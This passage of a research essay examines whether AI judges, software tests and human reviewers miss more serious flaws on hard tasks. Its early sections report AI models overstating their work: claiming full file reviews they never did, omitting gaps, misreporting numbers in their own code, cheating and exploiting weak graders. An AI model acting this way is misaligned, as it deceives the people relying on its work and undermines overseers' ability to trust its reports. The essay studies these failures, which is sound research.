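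Many of these flaws emerged as soon as someone asked. One model built a set of multi-step questions and accidentally included the answer to a middle step in the question. It presented a neat sample without comment, but identified the problem immediately when Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues. Severe flaws like this get through because nobody asks a simple question, and that is easier to fix than a flaw that no question would uncover.

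All of this is the experience of one researcher, Greenblatt, who calls his use of the models atypical. He often gave them very hard tasks and let them run unsupervised for long periods. He could not always tell whether a failure came from bad motives or a lack of skill. Anthropic has since replaced both models.

### Reports on later models

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what Greenblatt had described. They gave twelve later models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each set of files was small enough for the models to read in full, and the researchers had planted one to four defects in it. They counted a file as opened if the model had seen at least one line found only in that file.

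In 68% of runs the model left at least one file unopened. Four in five of those incomplete reviews were misleading, because the model either falsely claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. When the model falsely claimed to have read everything, it missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% when it had opened every file. Part of that difference may come from the jobs, since models opened every file far more often in some than in others. The model missed even more defects, 77%, when it told the user that its review was incomplete.

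In these jobs the AI model is itself a grader, and when it misses a defect but reports a full review, someone may accept flawed work because of checks that never happened. More capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues also found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce this behaviour. They suggest that a model can earn its reward on easy tasks by doing the work, but that on long or tedious tasks doing the work takes far more effort than claiming to have done it. They did not test whether training causes this.

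Serious cases appear to be rare in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used an AI judge to examine 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation. The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and in 0.1% of Transluce's own. Greenblatt had expected far fewer problems when people work closely with a model on typical programming tasks. However, the judge could flag only claims that the session record contradicted, so it would have missed any flaw that left no trace there.

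Results for the newest models are mixed. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average across a set of tests, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 seemed to overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The test took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

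Part of that test resembles Greenblatt's stories about AI reviewers, but here the reviewer was a person. An automatic grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After skimming the model's explanations, peralice thought the grader was broken. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what the solutions did.

### Will the problem go away?

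AI companies have good commercial reasons to fix overselling. Customers dislike paying for unfinished work, and the companies want reliable AI for their own research. Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70% that the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% that it would virtually disappear, on tasks as hard to check as his and as demanding for the models available by then. Progress need not be steady. Anthropic's audit found its Mythos 5.1 model slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall, though better than Mythos 5.

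Greenblatt made an exception for work that is very difficult to check, where he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist. In such work, experts often disagree, automatic tests are of little use, and judging an answer may be almost as hard as producing it. Companies could collect good training data for the research that makes models more capable, much of which is easy to measure, and leave the judging of safety research about as unreliable as before. If that happened, fewer flaws would get through overall, but a larger share of them would be in the work that is hardest to check.

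An AI that stopped overselling could still make honest mistakes. If a model tries hard on a problem beyond its ability, it may produce an answer that looks right both to the people checking it and to the model. Some critics think these mistakes could be more dangerous than overselling, because overselling also shows up on easier tasks, where people notice it.

The strongest reply for now is in Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that people could still understand what models were doing by reading the record of their work. AI assistance was useful because the records were long, but people did not yet need it to understand them. As long as that is true, developers can find out what happened in a given case and correct the training.

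Greenblatt's experience is compatible with Hubinger's view, because Hubinger describes what a careful reader could find, while Greenblatt describes what reviewers did find in the time they had. If most misses come from a lack of time or from not asking the right question, companies can lower the miss rate on important work by checking it more, as optimists expect. If a careful reader with plenty of time would still be fooled, more checking will do little. Hubinger expects that to happen with systems smarter than the people overseeing them, and Bowkis and colleagues think it already happens on some research questions, whoever does the research.

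### What should get through

If the pessimistic case is right, graders should miss a larger share of errors in work that is harder to check, even when they have extra time for it. Researchers could test this by planting equally severe errors in easy-to-check and hard-to-check work. How hard a task is to solve should by itself matter much less, at least where the grader has a reliable answer key.

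We would also expect the missed flaws to be central to the task. Reviewers of the hospital memo would correct the misspelt name but accept the wrong travel time. Software would pass its tests but lack the feature the user had asked for. Reviewers would do worse at checking a conclusion drawn from many results than at checking any one of those results. People who relied on the work would often be the ones to discover its serious flaws, long after a grader had passed it.

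Even if all these predictions came true, the covariance between stakes and misses could still be small. Plenty of work is hard to check but low-stakes, such as an essay on a minor poet, and graders could grade it badly without much harm. The full pessimistic claim also requires that work that is harder to check tends to have higher stakes.

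## Do graders make more mistakes on harder tasks?

Few experiments directly test the pessimists' prediction that graders miss a larger share of errors when work is harder to check. Most instead sort tasks by how hard they are to solve, which is easy to calculate from how often AI models succeed. Many also report a single accuracy figure that combines false acceptances and false rejections, although the two can follow very different patterns. On harder problems, AI judges reject many more correct answers, but the share of errors they miss rises only in some experiments. That share seems to depend more on the capability of the model that made the error than on the difficulty of the problem.

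### Judging without an answer key

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated the two errors in an experiment with 15 AI models, each used as both solver and grader. The experiment used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Every model answered every problem 64 times, and the average success rate across all the models was the measure of a problem's difficulty. The graders then judged a sample of the answers without seeing the answer key. Where possible, half the answers in the sample were wrong.

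The researchers split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. False rejections rose steeply with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that graders rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest. The miss rate showed no consistent trend with difficulty in any of the three subjects.

The difference may arise because many graders solved the problem themselves and compared the answer they were grading with their own. When a grader gets a hard problem wrong, it rejects correct answers. Zhou and colleagues had another AI model check a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts for mistakes in GPT-4o's own solutions. It found them in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

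A simple model shows why this habit affects the two errors differently. Suppose a grader accepts only answers that match its own, and it solves 95% of easy problems but 40% of hard ones. It rejects a correct answer whenever its own is wrong, so its false-rejection rate rises from 5% on easy problems to 60% on hard ones. It accepts a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. If it does so in one of every twenty cases where its own answer is wrong, its miss rate rises only from 0.25% to 3%.

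When a question has few possible answers, a grader's wrong answer is more likely to match the wrong answer it is grading. On a question with three options, a grader that always picks a wrong one will reject every correct answer and accept about half the wrong ones, which is worse than tossing a coin. Zhou and colleagues think this is why graders did worse than chance on some hard reasoning problems.

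Real miss rates were often far above 3%, so graders must also have accepted wrong answers for other reasons.

Most of these graders explained themselves fairly briefly before giving a verdict. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with two models that reason at length first, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" mode. Both missed a larger share of errors on harder problems in all three subjects. Perhaps long reasoning helps a grader most on problems it can solve, which would lower its miss rate on easy problems but leave the rate high on hard ones. If so, the rise in miss rate with difficulty does not mean that reasoning makes graders worse. Two models from one family are not much evidence, but they resemble today's strongest models more closely than the other graders do, and the result is what pessimists would expect.

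Using a more capable grader helped least on hard problems. On mathematics problems that models solved 10–30% of the time, grading accuracy, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, levelled off at about 65%, even for graders much better at mathematics. Being able to solve a problem also didn't guarantee accurate grading. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve almost all of the easiest problems, but their grading accuracy on them differed by about ten points.

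### Better solvers make better-hidden mistakes

The solver's ability had a much clearer effect on the miss rate. When Qwen2.5-72B graded mathematics, it caught 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the gap does not simply reflect strong models failing on harder problems.

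Weak models often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic mistakes or never reached an answer. Strong models made these errors less often. They might overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently to a wrong conclusion, so the grader had few signs that anything was wrong.

This can cancel much of the benefit of a better policy. Suppose a weak policy gets 700 of 1,000 problems wrong and a strong one gets 200 wrong. With the miss rates above, the grader accepts 224 of the weak policy's wrong answers and 166 of the strong one's. The strong policy makes 71% fewer mistakes, but the grader accepts only 26% fewer wrong answers from it.

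Judges overlooked similar things in a test with planted errors. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, inserted mistakes into 95 written proofs. AI judges that read each proof as a whole caught 83.2% of the mistakes, but only 62.5% of the hidden premises, which are assumptions that an argument relies on but never states. When the researchers rewrote the proofs to state what each step relied on, judges caught 90.6% of the hidden premises but did no better on arithmetic errors. The way work is presented can thus make an error hard to catch, even if the problem itself is no harder.

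Judges may also be responding to a capable model's style. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave AI judges pairs of answers to mathematics problems and asked whether both, one or neither was right. When only one answer was right, judges tended to favour the model that was better overall. If the weaker model had the right answer, they often identified it less than 20% of the time. The researchers could predict 70–75% of the verdicts from simple features of the language, such as patterns in the parts of speech.

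The same experiment shows that overall accuracy can be misleading. The best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, judged 90% of pairs correctly on grade-school problems and 61% on competition problems. But on pairs with exactly one right answer, its accuracy fell only from 78% to 72%. On those pairs, another judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, was slightly more accurate on competition problems (80%) than on grade-school problems (77%).

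The mix of pairs probably explains much of the larger drop. The leading judges recognized more than 95% of pairs in which both answers were right, and had most trouble when both were wrong. Harder problems produce fewer pairs of right answers and more pairs of wrong ones, so a judge's overall accuracy would fall even if it handled each kind of pair as well as before. The additional mistakes would mostly be false acceptances, in which the judge passes at least one wrong answer.

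### Vague requests and generous judges

Tasks can also become harder because the request is unclear. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on plans for using software tools. In one task, a user has measured the bacteria in a cheese and wants to know how fast they are growing, what storage temperature would be safe and how long the cheese would keep at that temperature. An AI model has to choose the right tools, fill in their inputs and call them in the right order.

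The researchers made three versions of each of 3,808 such tasks. The harder versions were worded more vaguely but had the same correct plan. This kind of difficulty is closer to how hard a plan is to check, because a judge has to work out what the user wanted before it can tell whether the plan is right. Six judges scored plans by five models, and the researchers compared their scores with those from a script that had the correct plan.

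When the judges did not see the correct plan, they agreed with the script less often as requests became vaguer. Verma and colleagues report agreement between 77% and 82% on the hard versions for most of the models, whichever judge they used. Individual combinations of judge and model ranged from 69% to 85%.

These figures are less impressive when compared with a hypothetical judge that gives every plan full marks, whose agreement with the script would equal the plans' average score. For plans by Llama-3.3-70B, that would be 96.1% on easy requests and 84.5% on hard ones. The six real judges' agreement was 94.5–95.7% and 83.3–84.6%, respectively, so they did essentially no better than approving everything. They did better than the hypothetical judge on plans by GPT-5.4, by roughly 5 to 8 points on hard requests.

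For Llama's plans, then, false acceptances probably account for most of the growth in error. Such errors can grow even if judges are no worse at spotting flaws on hard requests. A judge that approves every plan, for example, agrees with the script less often on hard requests only because more of those plans are flawed.

Some of this generosity came from the instructions, which told judges to give full marks by default. Changing the default to half marks raised agreement on hard requests by 4 to 6 points for plans by the two weakest models and by at most one point for plans by the other three.

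The script was also stricter than it needed to be. In one task, a plan had to check the size and the timing of a payment before combining the results. The model's plan made the checks in the opposite order from the script's version. Neither check depended on the other, but the script gave the plan only a third of the marks for ordering. A judge gave it full marks, which counted as a disagreement. A human reviewer who examined 120 of the hard tasks agreed with 92.7% of the script's scores.

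Seeing the correct plan helped some judges and hurt others. The plan for the cheese left out the final step, estimating how long the cheese would keep. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave this plan full marks for ordering when it had the correct plan, and half marks when it did not. Gemini also agreed with the script about as often when the researchers gave it the correct plan for a different task as when they gave it the right one, which suggests that it was not comparing the plans very carefully.

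*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges, all with a reference answer. The best judges were right 92–97% of the time on mathematics but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. People find HellaSwag questions easy, so the gap does not match human ideas of difficulty. These overall accuracies do not show whether the judges accepted more wrong answers or rejected more right ones.

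Some of these judges could give either a one-word verdict or a reasoned one. On mathematics, most of them were more accurate with one word, while on common-sense questions most were more accurate with reasoning. On one common-sense test, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71% to 95% when it could reason first. The extra scrutiny that optimists count on may therefore help with some kinds of work and not others.

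### More accepted errors from the same miss rate

Even a grader with the same miss rate on easy and hard tasks can accept far more wrong answers on the hard ones. Suppose it accepts 20% of wrong answers at every difficulty. On easy tasks, the policy gets 900 of 1,000 attempts right. The grader accepts 855 of those (95%) and 20 of the 100 wrong attempts, so about 2.3% of the accepted answers are wrong.

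On hard tasks, the policy gets only 50 of 1,000 attempts right. The grader rejects a larger share of correct work here, so it accepts only 30 of the 50 correct attempts (60%). It also accepts 190 of the 950 wrong attempts, so 86% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

In general, if *p* is the share of attempts that are correct, *a* the miss rate and *b* the false-rejection rate,

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p) × a / [(1 − p) × a + p × (1 − b)]

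The extra false rejections have only a small effect. If the grader accepted 95% of correct answers on hard tasks too, 80% of the accepted answers would still be wrong. That share is high mainly because the policy fails so often on hard tasks. To bring the share of accepted answers that are wrong on hard tasks down to 2.3%, the grader's miss rate there would have to fall from 20% to about 0.07%.

If a company gives the policy equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, 190 of every 210 errors the grader accepts, or about nine in ten, will be on hard tasks, even though the grader is equally good at catching mistakes on both.

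Because the miss rate here doesn't depend on difficulty, the covariance between stakes and misses could be zero even if hard tasks had much higher stakes. Most of the total loss could still come from hard tasks, because they produce nine and a half times as many flawed outputs.

If the policy retries until the grader accepts an answer, and each attempt is independent, accuracy on hard tasks rises only from 5% to 14%. The other 86% of accepted answers are still wrong. When Zhou and colleagues filtered real answers to the hardest mathematics problems, the gains were similarly modest, at about 10 percentage points or less, whether the grader was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

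These figures depend on the policy as well as the grader. If the policy learned to solve 90% of the hard tasks and the miss rate stayed the same, most of the accepted answers would be right. However, the results for stronger solvers suggest that the miss rate might not stay the same.

### Answer keys that reject right answers

Simple programs that compare answers with an answer key still make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers, even though the key should make it irrelevant how hard a question is to solve. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics questions, at least 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but the programs accepted only 86–93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted 35–58% of correct answers. Scientific answers can take more forms than a number can, so a program may fail to recognize a correct answer even when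 the question is easy.

The answer key can also be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. Its reviewers had to check that an answer was plausible, but they did not have to solve a question if they lacked the knowledge or if solving it would take more than five minutes. They also had to discard any exact-answer question that an AI model had already answered correctly.

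That rule was meant to keep the exam difficult, but it also favoured questions with wrong keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong key. If a model can solve 80% of the sound questions, the rule removes 760 of them and leaves 190. It removes hardly any of the 50 with wrong keys, because the model's correct answers to them count as failures. The share of questions with a wrong key therefore rises from 5% to about 21%.

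In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the whole exam with help from AI models. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions corrected only the explanation that came with an answer, which does not affect a model's score.

One faulty question concerned a method in which a small AI model drafts text and a larger one decides which words to accept. It asked how often the second model would accept a word if the two models were identical. The answer key gave a figure below 100%, on the grounds that computer chips introduce small numerical differences. In theory, the correct answer is exactly 100%, so a model taking the test would have lost the mark for giving it.

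AI models' scores rose by 30–40 percentage points on questions where the experts had changed the question or the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. Scores on the whole exam rose by about 7–10 points, which implies that roughly a quarter of the questions compared were faulty or had a faulty answer key. However, the reviewers used AI models' answers as evidence when deciding which questions to examine and how to repair them, so some of the increase may come from revisions that moved the key towards the answers models tend to give.

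Wrong answer keys also occur in less advanced material. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well AI models handle statistics, rechecked multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam, and none in a doctoral one. With so few questions, this shows only that a question can look hard because its key is wrong.

### Tests that reject working code

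Grading with software tests can lead to the same mistake. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, mostly bugs, from twelve open-source Python projects. An AI model gets a description of the problem and the existing code, then writes a change, which passes if it satisfies tests hidden from the model. Before the set's release in 2024, three engineers reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones.

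In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined by hand 40 of the 85 problems that none of the top five AI systems had solved, and judged 14 to be flawed. If the other 45 were flawed at the same rate, about 6% of the whole set would be flawed. Including problems that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They concluded that between 5% and 10% of the set was flawed, and noted that their standard was deliberately strict.

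OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a larger audit. The company chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), so by their count at least 16% of the whole set is seriously flawed.

Most of the flaws led the tests to reject good work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description had not mentioned. One set of tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", so any solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematics program, but its tests covered three.

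A model can still pass such tests if it already knows the missing details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a new setting that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. The tests were meant to measure programming skill, but they also rewarded having seen the project before.

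### Why audits of hard tasks find so many flaws

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and models fail some problems because the test is broken. The 59.4% therefore doesn't measure how often tests are broken on hard programming problems in general. As models improve, broken tests account for a larger share of their remaining failures.

Suppose a set has 450 sound problems and 50 broken ones that nobody can pass. The set never changes, but models improve:

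| Share of sound problems the model solves | Sound problems it fails | Broken problems it fails | Share of its failures that are broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 270 | 50 | 16% |
| 80% | 90 | 50 | 36% |
| 96% | 18 | 50 | 74% |

An auditor who looked only at the tasks a model failed would find that 16% were broken for the weakest model and 74% for the strongest, even though 10% of the whole set is broken in every case. This may explain part of the difference between the two audits of SWE-bench Verified, though they also used different reviewers and standards.

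This problem also arises outside audits. Researchers often define a hard task as one that models seldom pass. If a faulty grader rejects correct work, the task will look hard. Graders will then appear to err more on hard tasks, even if they made their mistakes at random.

Wrong answer keys could also have affected the experiment on AI judges. Zhou and colleagues used the keys to decide which problems were hard and which answers were right, so any problems with wrong keys would tend to end up in the hardest group. The researchers would count a false rejection when a judge correctly rejected an answer that matched a wrong key, and a miss when it accepted the true answer. How often this happened is unknown, but it probably explains only a small part of the gap between 0.6% and 49.0%.

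Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring difficulty independently of the grader. For SWE-bench Verified, engineers estimated how long a person would need to fix each problem: less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, and up to an hour for another 52%. Auditors could compare flaw rates across these groups using random samples. But only three problems had an estimate of more than four hours, so the comparison would show very little about how well tests work on large projects.

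### Tests that accept wrong answers

An audit of failures is also a poor way to find false acceptances. If a test lets broken code through, models pass it, so auditors have no reason to look at it.

Studies have found tests that accept faulty code. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack in which an AI model repeatedly tried to write a faulty change that would still pass the tests. It succeeded on 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified problems. Honest mistakes would presumably pass less often, since they aren't designed to get past the tests. Another study they cover compared the original tests for a set of short programming exercises with a more thorough set. The original tests accepted 15.3% of programs that the thorough ones rejected, but when researchers inspected these apparent false acceptances, only about half the programs were wrong.

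OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for both kinds of error in SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents working with a researcher then confirmed 200 of these, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and has withdrawn its earlier advice to use SWE-bench Pro.

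As before, many tests were too strict, but some checked too little of what the task required, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks and the agents in 4.1%, a larger disagreement than for any other flaw. When a correct program fails a test, there is an error message to investigate, but to find a missing test, someone has to think of what the program should have done and notice that no test checks it.

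Larger tasks give test writers more to overlook. If a program has ten independent features and the writer has a 5% chance of forgetting to test each one, there is a 40% chance that at least one goes untested. The audits do not show whether real tests follow this pattern, because the engineers in both reviewed only tasks already flagged as suspicious. That left 445 SWE-bench Pro tasks without a full review, and some of their tests could accept incomplete work. Counting such tests also would not show how serious the accepted flaws are, since a missing check might concern a rarely used option or the main feature.

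## How serious are the flaws that graders let through?

Graders usually miss more minor flaws than serious ones, but the dispute is about whether they catch serious flaws at a much higher rate. In two studies that allow a comparison, one of AI-written code and one of scientific peer review, graders caught serious flaws more often than minor ones. But if a serious flaw does a hundred times as much harm as a minor one, most of the harm from missed flaws would still come from the serious ones.

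### Code that passes its tests

In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a study of AI-written patches (proposed code changes) that had passed automatic tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide whether to merge a patch into a project's official version, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which were which.

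The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had accepted all of them before. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%. After this correction, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests.

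Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The most serious was that the patch did not fix the problem or had bugs of its own. Damage to other parts of the program was somewhat less serious, and poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that broke the project's rules, was the least serious. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), the software executive Simon Ritter observes that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for damaging other code. But many rejections were for basic functional errors, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

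The mix of flaws varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without working properly. Claude Opus 4 had only a slightly higher acceptance rate, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where OpenAI's GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

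Among Anthropic's models, the flaws that the tests missed seem to have become milder after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 fits this pattern, since its main weakness was the mildest kind of flaw. The evidence is limited, though, because only 30 to 63 patches per model passed the tests, and the human solutions to these problems changed just 17 lines of code on average. The essay *Are LLMs not getting better* argues from the same data that acceptance rates have not risen since early 2025, and notes that nobody has measured them as carefully for later models. Both could be true, because maintainers can reject patches just as often as before even if the missed flaws are milder.

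Rejection is also an imperfect measure of severity. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set from the AI company Cognition in which maintainers decide which faults are bad enough to block a patch. In one task, a model had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a multi-line warning but printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text, but the maintainer treated the direct printing as a reason to refuse the patch, because a later change to the function could send the lines to different places.

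METR's maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. Before any correction for the human patches, the gap between the tests' pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 points. It fell to 23.8 points when METR counted every patch that was more than 80% ready as acceptable. So only about a third of the disagreement concerned nearly finished patches, which suggests that the maintainers weren't rejecting patches mostly over trifles. The rest needed more work, although some of that work may have been on style.

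An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, recorded every kind of flaw in each patch, not only the main one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand. Four had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

| Flaw | Share of the 11 patches that failed the tests | Number of the 4 patches that passed |
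|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 3 |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 3 |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 2 |

The tests were better at catching the most serious flaw, a missing or wrong main function. Only one of the 12 patches with that flaw passed (about 8%). Patches with each of the other flaws passed 22% to 29% of the time. That is about what we would expect if those flaws had no effect on whether a patch passed, since 27% of all the patches passed.

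This is the pattern optimists predict, and 12 of the 13 flaws in the accepted patches were of the milder kinds. METR's reviewers estimated that fixing one of these patches would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work had taken. Yet if the one functional failure did a hundred times as much harm as each of the other flaws, it would account for 89% of the total harm. The 8% share of functional failures is very uncertain because it is based on a single case. METR had also chosen tasks that came with many good tests.

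### Broken requirements and security holes

Newer models still write code that passes its tests without doing what the user asked. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent examine 4,487 solutions that models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 had written for five sets of programming tasks. All the solutions had passed the tasks' own tests. The agent looked for requirements that a solution might have broken and wrote a new test for each. A new test counted only if the official solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the request had asked for that behaviour. Of the 4,487 solutions, 34.4% failed at least one of these tests.

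The share varied widely between the sets, but the tests' miss rate barely changed. The miss rates in the last column below are estimates that count every solution that failed the original tests as flawed.

| Task set | Solutions | Passed the original tests | Passed but broke a requirement | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 25% |
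| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 23% |

GPT-5.6 wrote all the solutions for both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Its accepted solutions were about four times as likely to be flawed on Pro, which has longer tasks, mostly because the model failed more often there. The true miss rates are probably higher than these estimates, because some solutions that failed the original tests were correct and the agent will have overlooked some flaws. But a stricter test can also reject working code. In the earlier study of short programming exercises, only about half of the apparent false acceptances were real bugs.

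Yao and colleagues count each flawed solution once, regardless of severity, and their examples range from trivial to fatal. One program had to replace selected items in a list, such as every second one, and went wrong when the new values came from the same list, which few users would ever try. Another had to save a compressed copy of some data. The original tests checked only that the copy was smaller than another file, so the solution cut off the end of the data whenever the copy was too large, leaving a file that nobody could open.

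Some serious flaws get through because the tests don't check for them. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), the best agent wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but 79.3% of that code had security holes. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) found similar results for newer agents on 450 tasks that required working code but didn't mention security. The six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the highest rate for code that was both working and secure was only 25.1%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. At least two thirds of each agent's working code was insecure.

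Those 450 tasks came from real vulnerabilities, so insecure code is probably less common in everyday programming. Still, the results show a weakness in the argument that large flaws are easier to notice. A program can work perfectly for every customer while leaking their passwords, and a worse leak would not make an ordinary test of the program's functions any more likely to fail.

A test aimed only at security can have the opposite weakness, because a patch can pass it by disabling the feature under attack. *CodeMechanic* (2026) describes a system that repairs security holes and a check that repeats the original attack to see whether it still works. Of the 51 patches that passed this check, 17 were equivalent to the developers' own repair, 17 stopped the attack but were less complete, and 17 broke something the program was supposed to do.

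### What readers of text overlook

People who read AI-written text can notice flaws that nobody thought to test for, but they tend to respond most to what is easy to see. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) asked one group of online workers to give news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides an overall score from 1 to 5, and a different group to mark specific errors in the same texts.

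A refusal to answer lowered the overall score by about 0.95 points, a formatting error by about 0.76, a factual error by about 0.35, and misrepresenting information in the request by about 0.21. In a news summary, a false statement is usually a more severe flaw than the wrong format, yet factual errors lowered the score less than half as much as formatting errors. A model trained on these scores would gain more from fixing its formatting than from getting its facts right.

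Part of the difference may come from how Hosking and colleagues measured it. Workers agreed closely about which answers were refusals but much less about which contained factual errors, since checking facts takes more effort. If the second group overlooked some factual errors, the study counted some inaccurate texts as accurate, which would make factual errors appear to lower ratings less than they did.

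The second group did overlook many of them, especially in confident writing. In another experiment, the researchers told the AI models to answer cautiously or assertively, then themselves checked a sample of the answers. Workers underestimated the rate of factual errors by about 16 percentage points in ordinary answers, about 5 in cautious ones, and about 22 in assertive ones. They also tended to give assertive answers higher overall scores.

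The models in that study, such as Llama 2 13B, are long out of date, but recent work suggests that surface features still influence people's judgments. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared AI outputs that researchers had deliberately varied in quality. They chose the better one 66.9% of the time, usually after about two minutes. Roughly two thirds of their advantage over guessing was associated with the length of the outputs. If the part associated with length reflected no real judgment, they would otherwise have been right only about 56% of the time. But better answers are often longer for good reasons, so this estimate probably overstates the problem.

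AI judges can favor formatting more than people do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five AI judges with human readers on pairs of answers, one with formatting such as headings and lists and the other in plain prose. People chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. Four of the judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human figure. That figure comes from only two people judging 30 pairs.

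These two studies cover length and layout, so they don't show how many factual errors a confident tone now hides. Today's models probably make fewer factual errors than those of 2023, but readers may be less likely to notice the remaining ones if they appear in fluent, well-organized answers.

### Planted errors in scientific papers

Planting errors of known severity gives a more direct comparison. Medical journals began doing this with their own reviewers in the 1990s. For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a drug trial with ten major and thirteen minor errors. They sent it to reviewers for an emergency-medicine journal, and about 200 returned a review.

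On average, these reviewers found about a third of the major errors and a little under a quarter of the minor ones. About two thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results didn't support the paper's conclusions, which is one of the most severe flaws a paper can have.

Reviewers missed about 66% of the major errors and 77% of the minor ones. They caught major errors more often, as optimists expect, but the difference is small. Their miss rate for major errors was more than 80% of their miss rate for minor ones, whereas in the earlier example with stakes of 100 to 1, that ratio had to be below 9% for minor flaws to cause most of the loss. The real difference may be even smaller, since a reviewer who has found good reasons to reject a paper might not bother to list its small mistakes.

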